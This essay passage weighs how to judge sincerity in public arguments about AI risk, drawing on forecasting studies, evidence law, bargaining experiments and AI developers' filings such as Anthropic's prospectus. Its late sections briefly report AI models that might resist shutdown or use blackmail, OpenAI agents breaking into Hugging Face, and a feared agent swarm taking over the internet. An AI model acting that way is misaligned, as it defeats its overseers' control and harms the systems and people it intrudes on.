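So even the best question would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where nothing happens and the concerned participant becomes less worried. This is easy to miss if one imagines the crux as a disaster that convinces the skeptics.

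Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The conditions she gives for changing her mind will therefore be either events she considers unlikely or ones that would change her estimate only slightly. When a critic complains that a skeptic demands extraordinary evidence, the demand may simply follow from the skeptic's low estimate.

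The groups also disagreed more about when AI might go badly wrong than about whether it might. The concerned group's median probability of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, or a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. An event before 2030 can't settle much of this disagreement.

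Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would make catastrophe more or less likely. Ten of the 22 said that world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would make it more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. If a speaker says that growth would change her mind but not in which direction, she can claim support from either result.

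### What a missing crux says about good faith

These participants had less reason to posture than most people who argue about AI. The researchers chose them partly for being collaborative, paid them by the hour and hid their names in the report. If such people share few near-term cruxes after weeks of work, then two opponents' failure to find one in a public debate is very weak evidence that either is dishonest. The experiment can't exclude motivated reasoning, which Rosenberg and colleagues mention as a possible reason views moved so little. With only 22 people, many of the cruxes' rankings could also be due to chance.

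Failing to name anything that would change one's own mind is different. For at least half of the participants in each group, the answer to some question was at least 5% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. These participants could say what would change their views, even though it often wouldn't change their opponents' views.

Some of those conditions were about other people. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds. Relying on colleagues in this way can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. One skeptic said that if safety researchers became less worried, his response would depend on why. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, new evidence may never change anyone's mind. A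 listener can ask a speaker who gives this kind of answer what she thinks would persuade her colleagues.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had run experiments with their rivals, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's intuition holds, a kind of progress that asking whether people changed their minds doesn't capture.

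### Conditions tied to action

A speaker can also say what she would do if something happened, whether or not it changed her estimate. Holden Karnofsky (2024), who has written about AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this an if-then commitment, of the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be ...". If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays. For example, a company might promise that if a model can walk a novice through building a biological weapon, the company will not release it until thieves can be reliably stopped from copying it.

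The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if-then commitments are appealing because people can adopt them without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a campaigner who puts it at 25% could sign the same commitment, and the skeptic would expect to give up almost nothing by signing. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks for such commitments, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar.

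An if-then commitment is a better test of conduct than a promise to change one's mind, because outsiders can see whether a company delays a release but not whether it is worried. It reveals less about belief. A company might sign because it fears the capability, because it thinks the capability will never arrive, or because its customers like the commitment. These companies would behave alike until a model had the capability, when the commitment would first become hard to keep. Much also depends on who decides that a model has reached the threshold and on whether the company can rewrite the promise first, as Anthropic later did with its pledge to pause.

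Governments could use the same form. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a proposal by prominent researchers for a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses in advance. Listeners could then ask a politician who says it is too early to regulate AI whether she would vote now for a rule that takes effect only if a named danger appears. If she is right that the danger is remote, the rule will rarely take effect.

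She may have honest reasons to refuse. Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold costs money, and a legislature may set the threshold badly or lower it later. But if she rejects every proposed trigger and suggests none herself, it starts to look as if she would always say it is too early.

### Moved goalposts

Sometimes a speaker changes a condition just as it is about to be met. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but the speaker may have found a real fault in the test. Suppose a skeptic said in 2025 that she would raise her estimate if an AI system passed a certain hacking test by the end of 2027. In 2027 a system passes, and she says the test doesn't count because it has only fifteen questions.

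The first question is whether she announced the change. If she publicly explained why she was dropping the old test, readers can judge her reason. If she just started talking about a different test, she was probably hoping nobody would notice.

Her complaint about the fifteen questions would be more convincing if she had made it before anyone knew the result, because she would have been discounting a possible failure as well as a possible pass. A complaint made afterward can still be correct, since people often inspect a test closely only when it surprises them, but a listener can check how she treated earlier results. Fifteen questions are too few to prove that a system has a skill or that it lacks one, so if she cited earlier failures on the same test as evidence that AI was weak, she is applying the objection only where it helps her.

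When a speaker changes what she has said, the change is most reassuring if it weakens her own side's case. An advocate of precaution might withdraw a favorite example of AI deception after learning that the researchers had instructed the model to deceive. Someone who cared only about winning would have kept quiet about the instruction. A change that helps the speaker needs a better explanation and a new statement of what would change her mind, to replace the old one.

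One convenient revision is weak evidence of bad faith, but a series can be stronger evidence. If honest revisions were independent and equally likely to help or hurt a speaker, five in a row would all help her only one time in 32. Real revisions are less independent, because many AI tests share the same faults, and a careful skeptic might discard five of them for a single good reason.

Listeners also need a record of what speakers previously said would change their minds. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, argues that AI companies should act as if they had written commitments years ago. It suggests that people in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception, among other things. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list. The argument is a useful prompt for anyone whose standards have drifted, but it can't show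 that a particular person changed theirs, because the list was written after the events and nobody had agreed to it in 2020. A skeptic could also reply that she would have asked for more even then.

### If the danger is a black swan

Someone who holds the black swan framing can object that this test, like registered forecasts, favors people who extrapolate from trends. Those people can list the milestones they expect, but she cannot name an observation that would change her mind or a trigger for a commitment.

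She is right about the event itself and that we learn little by waiting. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. Ten years without one would lower her confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 48%. Under the coherence rule, she should be slightly reassured, but nobody could expect her to announce it.

But she can say what would change her mind about the framing itself, just as she can register a forecast of how often other people's predictions will fail. She might say, for instance, that if published risk assessments turn out to have described eight of the next ten serious AI accidents in advance, she will accept that people can foresee most AI dangers. She could reasonably add that a catastrophe might differ from ordinary accidents, so she would update less. If she says that no record of successful warnings, however long, would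 move her, she is treating unpredictability as a claim that no evidence could count against.

She also doesn't have to give a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting two numbers. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, counting only the side you know has one, and its plausibility is 4/6, counting every side that could. If you then learn that one of the three uncertain sides is blank, the plausibility falls to 3/6 and the belief stays at 1/6. An honest believer in black swans could likewise say which discoveries would rule out some of the dangers she can't yet exclude, and how far they would lower the plausibility she reports.

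If-then commitments are harder to adapt, because a list of dangerous capabilities will omit the one nobody thought of. A company could also promise to stop using a model that does something its evaluators had said it couldn't do. Companies would argue about which surprises were serious enough, but the promise wouldn't require anyone to predict them. Someone who says AI danger will come without warning, but opposes stopping when a model surprises its makers, should explain what they should do instead.

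## Whether the framing moves when incentives move

Someone who wants to keep using an AI model after it has surprised its makers may think that stopping would do more harm, or she may own shares in the company. One way to find out how much the shares influence her view is to look up what she said before she owned them.

A speaker in good faith would keep her framing even if it stopped serving her interests. Listeners rarely get to observe this, because most people's interests change little from year to year. But sometimes a speaker takes a new job, sells her shares, or finds that a new government rewards different opinions. Anyone with a record of her statements can then check whether her framing changed too.

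### Comparing speakers before and after

When a speaker's framing changes after their incentives do, the cause may be new evidence about AI, which also changes quickly. A researcher who joined an AI company in 2024 and sounds calmer in 2026 may just be reacting to two years of new results. The test therefore needs to compare the change in that researcher's framing with the change among similar speakers whose incentives stayed the same, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

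Suppose a group of researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%. Some join AI companies that pay partly in shares, and the rest stay at universities. Two years later, someone asks them all again.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired a stake | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| No new stake | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | −6 points | −6 points |

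The university group's 2-point change reflects whatever moved everyone, such as reassuring safety tests, which leaves 6 points to explain. This subtraction is valid only if, without a stake, the new employees would have changed their minds as much as the university group did. To apply the same method to framings, a listener could compare the share of each speaker's public statements that present AI dangers as foreseeable, instead of comparing probabilities.

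The 6-point difference could also be due to chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, comparing one new employee with five people who stayed at universities gives a standard error of about 6.6 points, larger than the difference itself. With eight people in each group, the standard error falls to 3 points, and the difference reaches the common threshold of two standard errors. So the test works better on groups than on individuals. Even then, colleagues influence each other's views, so eight of them are not eight independent cases.

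### Other explanations for the change

The comparison group can rule out new evidence as an explanation only if both groups saw the same evidence, and they may not have. People at AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, and the new employees may be calmer because those tests went well.

Comparing people's risk estimates before and after they leave an AI company can help, because they keep what they learned there. If an employee's estimate fell from 18% while she held shares and returned to 18% soon after she left and sold them, private information doesn't easily explain both changes. She could still have learned something alarming just before leaving, or an agreement not to criticize the company could have expired.

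A new role can also bring legal duties. Lawyers may review what a company officer says because her remarks can move the share price, and an official may have to speak for her department. These duties affect what a person says in public without changing what she thinks. If she puts the risk at 12% in speeches and 18% in an anonymous survey, her duties may explain the gap. An insincere speaker would show the same gap, though, so a listener also needs to know what the job forbids.

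A researcher's change of mind may also come before her change of job. If she is already becoming less worried, she is more likely to accept a job at an AI company, and perhaps more likely to get an offer. A listener can check when her estimate of the risk started to fall. But even a fall that began a year before she joined could be motivated, since she may already have been hoping for the job. The most useful cases are changes in incentives that speakers didn't choose, such as when a new owner buys their employer.

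### Statements made before the motive

Under the common law, if a lawyer accused a witness of inventing testimony for some motive, the other side could respond with an earlier statement that matched the testimony, but only if the witness had made it before the motive arose. Courts have therefore long had to decide when a motive began.

In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the federal rules of evidence kept this condition. A father was accused of sexually abusing his young daughter, and the defense argued that the allegations were invented so that she could stay with her mother. Six prosecution witnesses reported seven statements the girl had made out of court. According to the legal archive Oyez, the justices ruled 5 to 4 that such statements could rebut the defense's claim only if she had made them before the alleged motive arose, but they did not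 rule that she was lying.

The majority accepted that later statements might have some value, but thought these "shed but minimal light" on the alleged motive. The child might have told the babysitter and the doctors the same story whether she was telling the truth or lying to stay with her mother.

A warning about AI is better evidence of an independent view if the speaker gave it before she had an incentive to. Suppose a critic claims that a researcher warns about AI only because she now sells safety audits. If people whose views depend on such a business and people whose views don't are both 90% likely to repeat their warnings after starting one, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. If 90% of people with independent views had already given the same warnings before they had the business in mind, compared with 30% of the others, an old warning has a ratio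 of 3. It would raise a neutral listener's confidence that her view is independent of the business from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, what Dario Amodei said about AI risk before he co-founded Anthropic is better evidence of whether his view is independent of the company than anything he has said since.

A statement made before a new motive arose can rebut only the accusation about that motive. Before she sold audits, the researcher may have needed grants, and alarming papers may have helped her get them. New York has a similar rule, and New York Courts' *8.31 Prior Consistent Statement* quotes a decision that describes usable statements as those made when "there was no motive to falsify". Read literally, that would exclude much of what AI experts have said.

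The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit also lists the requirement that the witness testify and face cross-examination. Public arguments about AI seldom have a similar requirement. A speaker can point to a blog post from 2015 without having to explain the other posts from that year.

### How US employment guidance treats sincerity

US law also deals with sincerity in other settings, such as when a government agency's official reasons may be pretexts or when employees ask for time off on religious grounds. Employers must accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces this law, and its *Section 12* (2021) explains how to assess sincerity.

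Three of the factors that may undermine an employee's credibility are:

- behavior markedly inconsistent with the belief
- a request for a benefit that people would be likely to want for secular reasons
- suspicious timing, as when the employee has already asked for the same benefit on secular grounds.

Suspicion could arise if an AI lobbyist opposed a bill last year because compliance would cost too much, and opposes it this year because AI is too unpredictable to regulate. She is making a new argument for the same outcome. The argument may still be sincere, but listeners would want to know what she learned in between.

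The EEOC treats no single factor as decisive. Beliefs change, and an employee may have hidden a religious practice while applying for the job because she feared discrimination. An AI researcher who begins warning the public only after she resigns may similarly have kept quiet to protect her job. Her statements changed with her incentives, but she could have been less honest when she was silent. The EEOC also tells employers that they should ordinarily assume a request is sincere, and seek more information only if they have an objective reason to doubt it.

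The EEOC's guidance separates sincerity from the reasons someone came to believe. An employee who adopted her spouse's religion to please her in-laws can now be a sincere believer, and the EEOC doesn't review why she first adopted it. By contrast, comparing what a speaker says before and after incentives change tests what the belief depends on, and reveals much less about whether the speaker holds it.

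### Speaking and acting against one's interests

Self-interest is a poor explanation for a statement that hurts the speaker. US courts usually exclude hearsay, but one exception in the federal rules covers a statement by someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to her finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision-maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one. For example, a regulator might think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous and be willing to block it only if that chance exceeds 60%. If a neutral adviser judges both safe and dangerous models correctly 80% of the time, her warning would raise the regulator's estimate only to 50%, so her advice couldn't change the decision.

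Another adviser leans toward approval, so she warns about only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of danger and raises the regulator's estimate from 20% to 67%, so the regulator blocks the model. Her reassurance lowers the 20% estimate only to about 14%, while the neutral adviser's lowers it to 6%. These figures are invented, but they show how advice that goes against an adviser's bias can be unusually persuasive, provided the regulator knows which way she leans.

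Actions can be more informative than statements if they cost an insincere speaker more. The economist Michael Spence worked out the idea in the 1970s using education. If studying is harder for less able workers, a degree can tell employers who is able even if the student learned nothing useful. A signal of this kind separates two types of people when:

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere

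An executive who owns $10 million of shares in an AI company might tell legislators that AI progress is about to stall. If she believes this, she may expect her shares to fall to $6 million, so selling now would save her $4 million. If she privately expects rapid progress, she may expect them to reach $20 million, so selling would cost her $10 million. If being believed is worth only $3 million to her, she won't take that loss to support a claim she thinks is false, so legislators can reasonably ask why if she keeps all her shares.

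A large sacrifice does not necessarily show that someone is sincere. Resignations such as those of Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon are harder to interpret than this share sale, because an insincere employee would give up the same salary as a sincere one. Resigning is evidence of sincerity only if something makes it easier for sincere employees, such as not wanting to help build a technology they consider dangerous.

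The share sale also can't expose an executive who has talked herself into believing that progress will stall, because she expects the shares to fall and sells them. Experiments suggest that people talk themselves into beliefs quite easily.

### Assigned roles in bargaining

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people became biased simply by taking a side. In the main series, researchers randomly assigned participants to act as plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case materials and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading them. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

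Random assignment and shared evidence remove most of the rival explanations. Participants couldn't choose the role that matched their opinions, and neither side had private information. They also had a reason to be honest. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version with 98 business students in which accurate predictions earned money or points toward a grade. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions still differed by an average of $21,783, when the judge's award was $30,560. There, 35% of the pairs failed to settle and had to accept the judge's award and pay legal fees.

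*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment that varied when people learned their roles. Some participants knew their side before reading the case, while others read it and made their predictions first. Knowing the role in advance widened the gap in predictions by 0.93 standard deviations and the gap in views of a fair settlement by 1.09. A later replication found smaller effects of 0.39 and 0.65. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, so it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an opinion formed without a stake.

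The before-and-after test can miss bias that develops slowly. A researcher who studied AI for ten years before joining a company may keep her old view at first and then become biased gradually as she interprets new evidence. Comparing her statements six months apart might show no change. Someone who first learns about AI risk after joining may be more biased, but the test can't be applied to her because she has no earlier view to compare.

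Telling people about the bias didn't help. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having them list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, it reduced the gap in predictions to $4,676 and the share of pairs that failed to settle to 4%. A student who privately predicted one award and reported another would have had little reason to stop after listing weaknesses, so the improvement suggests that the students had really been overlooking the evidence against them.

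The participants in the mock lawsuit were students, so the results may not apply to executives. Babcock and Loewenstein also report a bias about fairness among negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but those negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides. Autor adds that the negotiators' survey answers may have been strategic.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

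Debating tournaments randomly assign experienced speakers to sides. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. In each round, the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before speaking. They answered similar questions after the hour-long debate.

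One motion was that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without internal border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning a cash prize. The debaters also estimated whether teams arguing for the motion would win in the other rooms, so that their opinion of their own speaking skills would not affect the answer. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

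The table shows how much more the debaters arguing for a motion favored it than those arguing against it.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that its side wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The later figure for winning comes only from the two online tournaments, where the gap before the debate had been 6.9 points. Before the debate, the first two gaps were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the donation gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The average across all three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suggest that those studies may have used especially divisive topics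 and that journals may have favored large effects.

The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but Schwardmann and colleagues, who published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, describe it as robust to the debate and to a larger prize. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts, but no less about which side would win. Debaters at the online tournaments could name more arguments for the opposing side after the debate than before (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), yet there was no clear evidence that the two sides' views converged. The next day, about 80% of the bias about facts remained.

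The bias may also have helped the debaters, since those whose beliefs matched their assigned side received higher scores from the judges. If the same is true at AI companies, executives who believe the convenient framing may be better at persuading legislators than those who are pretending, and so more likely to be chosen to testify.

Both sides moved by similar amounts, so each accounted for roughly half of the 7-point gap about facts. In the invented example, people who joined AI companies moved 6 points more than the comparison group. The scales differ, because the debaters' answers averaged close to 50%, but a 6-point change would not require anyone to lie. The debaters had spent only 15 minutes preparing for an assignment they knew was random, whereas an AI executive may defend the same position for years while her wealth depends on it.

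### When dependence matters more than sincerity

A framing that follows the speaker's incentives is therefore evidence that she would probably have said something else if her interests had been different. It is poor evidence that she is insincere, because a liar, a bullshitter and a motivated reasoner could all produce the 6 points.

The best-known evidence that claims shift with incentives comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results for effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. They did no worse on standard checks such as how researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Funding wasn't assigned at random, and companies may choose to fund trials of products that are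 more likely to work. But a doctor can decide how far to trust a sponsored trial without knowing whether its investigators were sincere.

If forty employees of AI companies sign a letter saying that nobody can foresee the dangers of AI, their sincerity matters less to a legislator than whether their jobs would have led them to sign it regardless of the evidence. The legislator would learn more from people who held the same view before they joined, or who still hold it after leaving and selling their shares.

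Dependence is also more useful to know about when designing an institution. Penalties for lying won't stop evaluators from persuading themselves that a client's model is safe. A government could instead have them record their judgments before they learn which company built the model, much as some participants in the bargaining experiment read the case before they learned their side. It could also require them to list the strongest evidence against their conclusion.

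Insincerity matters more to an investigator who can demand private documents, because an executive who lied to a legislature may have told her colleagues what she really thought. An executive who had persuaded herself that her claims were true probably told her colleagues the same thing she told the legislature.

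## The tests applied to AI developers

Outsiders can read few of the AI companies' private documents, so they have to judge developers mostly by their public conduct. Some developers publicly warn people about their own products, which is unusual. Critics offer three explanations. The warnings may be good advertising, since a model capable enough to threaten humanity could presumably do ordinary business work. Talk of extinction may distract people from harms that AI is already doing. Or it may lead to rules that only big, well-connected companies can meet, as Sacks and Andreessen alleged.

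Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the second charge in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She says the industry is talking about existential risk again while neglecting present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

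### Alexander's defence of the developers

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For his first point, he cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half of the researchers put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

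The survey is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander gives one figure for everybody rather than separate figures for people inside and outside the companies. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. And a company can exploit a fear it didn't create, as Andreessen's bootleggers profited from sincere Baptists.

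Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, although by his own account Hinton worked at Google until 2023. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. People with a stake in AI can evidently be worried about it or not.

His second point is stronger. On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At the time, Amodei had no job in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and he hoped they could cooperate instead.

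The 2013 discussion, like the prior statements that US courts accept, came before the alleged motive. It is therefore good evidence against the claim that Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

But Amodei's sincerity in 2013 doesn't guarantee that his views in 2026 are independent of his interests. He now holds at least three beliefs, which are that AI could destroy humanity, that a careful company should build it anyway, and that developers should slow down together. The 2013 discussion is evidence that he holds the first independently, and the 2017 interview is evidence for the third, since he wanted companies to cooperate years before he ran one. Neither is much evidence for the second, the one on which his fortune depends. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study moved towards their assigned side after only 15 minutes of preparation, whereas Amodei has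 been defending Anthropic's existence since 2021.

Alexander's remaining point, that the plot would be a poor one, depends on how much the warnings hurt and help the developers. They have certainly done some harm. President Trump dismisses talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Warnings that make voters want less AI are also a poor way to sell it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes one poll in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and another in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop its development.

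Investors were less easily put off. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, but priced them at $83, and on 19 November 2026 they opened at $111.50. The warnings didn't ruin the sale, though these prices don't show that they helped it. People also try foolish schemes, so "this would be dumb" is weaker evidence than "he said this in 2013". Even if Alexander is right that nobody planned anything, he has refuted only a conspiracy, and motivated reasoning needs no plan. An executive who finds that warnings bring good publicity and little trouble with investors may keep giving them.

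### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. The public version appeared on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages dealt with risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

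In the sentence that journalists quoted most, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a softer version, also without a probability, in which such systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly".

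Anthropic's leaders have been more specific elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as The State of AI reports.

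Before comparing these statements, we need to check which outcomes each one covers. Amodei's 25% figure, given in September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that included destabilised societies and severe misuse of AI as well as existential threats. So his figure isn't simply a probability of extinction, and it doesn't measure the same thing as Hubinger's. The prospectus's phrase "could pose existential risks" is consistent with both numbers, and would be equally consistent with 0.1%. The prospectus is therefore vaguer than the speeches, but it doesn't contradict them.

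Readers of the prospectus disagreed about whether it was alarming. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated AI alignment mostly as a routine problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

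Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they were comparing the prospectus with different things. Nolan was comparing it with other companies' filings, and a sentence about the end of humanity is extraordinary by that standard. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, devoted 38 of the 277 pages in its filing (14%) to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic devoted 28%. Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say the rest of the time. Someone who believes there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die would not normally mention it in a conditional clause among warnings about data centers and staff retention.

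Page counts are a poor guide to good faith because long lists of risks are common, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The law encourages long lists because investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company left out, but have little to sue about if it listed a danger that never arrived.

The State of AI argued that Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a filing. This is half right, because signing makes it risky to overstate the company's prospects or hide a danger, but overstating a danger remains fairly safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of sincere companies with Anthropic's technology would list extinction as a risk, and that 85% of cynical ones would do so on their lawyers' advice.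 The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so seeing the risk listed should raise a neutral listener's confidence in the company's honesty from 50% to 53%.

The law also affects whether a company presents danger as predictable. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic told investors that training can give a model unexpected abilities, which the company might discover only once customers are using it. This is close to a black swan framing, which would be a useful defense if something went wrong. But in September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The two statements differ in scope, since an overall trend can be visible even when particular abilities are surprising. Still, after such a warning Anthropic could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the swarm. A speaker who cared only about legal protection would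 have kept quiet, so the warning counts slightly in Amodei's favor.

A sharper conflict appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus, published 24 days earlier, that Anthropic would not pace frontier development on its own. It would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it wanted everything else to apply to the whole industry.

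An innocent reading depends on "pace" having two meanings. Anthropic could hold back a model until it passes the company's tests and still decline to slow its research in general unless competitors slow theirs. But Amodei's words are broader, and the public would probably take them as a promise to stop if necessary, whatever rivals did. Anthropic could settle the question by saying what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it and its own next model had failed a safety test.

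Outsiders can't yet make this comparison for OpenAI because its prospectus isn't public. The company filed confidentially for an IPO, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to sell shares in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. When the prospectus is published, readers will be able to compare it with chief executive Sam Altman's speeches about dangerous AI.

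### What other companies disclose

Two studies give a baseline for judging Anthropic's prospectus. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports that public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers also closely read the AI passages from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology firms. Most passages were about legal and competitive risks, boilerplate was common, and none of the companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities.

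The big technology firms tended to blame harm on other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in developing it. Meta, for instance, said it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with the technology. Companies only have to report risks that matter to their business or investors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may also discourage them from admitting technical faults. Lawyers therefore have reasons to add general risks to these reports and remove specific ones.

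In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond annual reports to ethics principles, governance documents and other public statements. They coded 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its makers' or users' goals. None of the top 100 acknowledged the danger of companies racing each other at the expense of safety.

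The listed developers mostly acknowledged a present harm and left out rogue AI, which counts against the claim that developers talk about rogue AI to distract people from present harms. The study can't be used to clear Anthropic or OpenAI of that charge, however, because it covers only companies that were already on the stock market.

It also weakens the legal explanation for Anthropic's candor. Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down or engage in blackmail. Many of the listed developers face the same American rules, yet most of the group didn't mention misalignment. The law rewards companies for listing risks, but evidently doesn't force them to list misalignment. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Saeri and colleagues collected their documents in early 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that,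 it was much harder for a developer to leave out rogue AI.

### Predictions with dates

Leaders of AI companies make many predictions, but few that anyone can score. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had predicted a year earlier that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger lists both predictions as failures.

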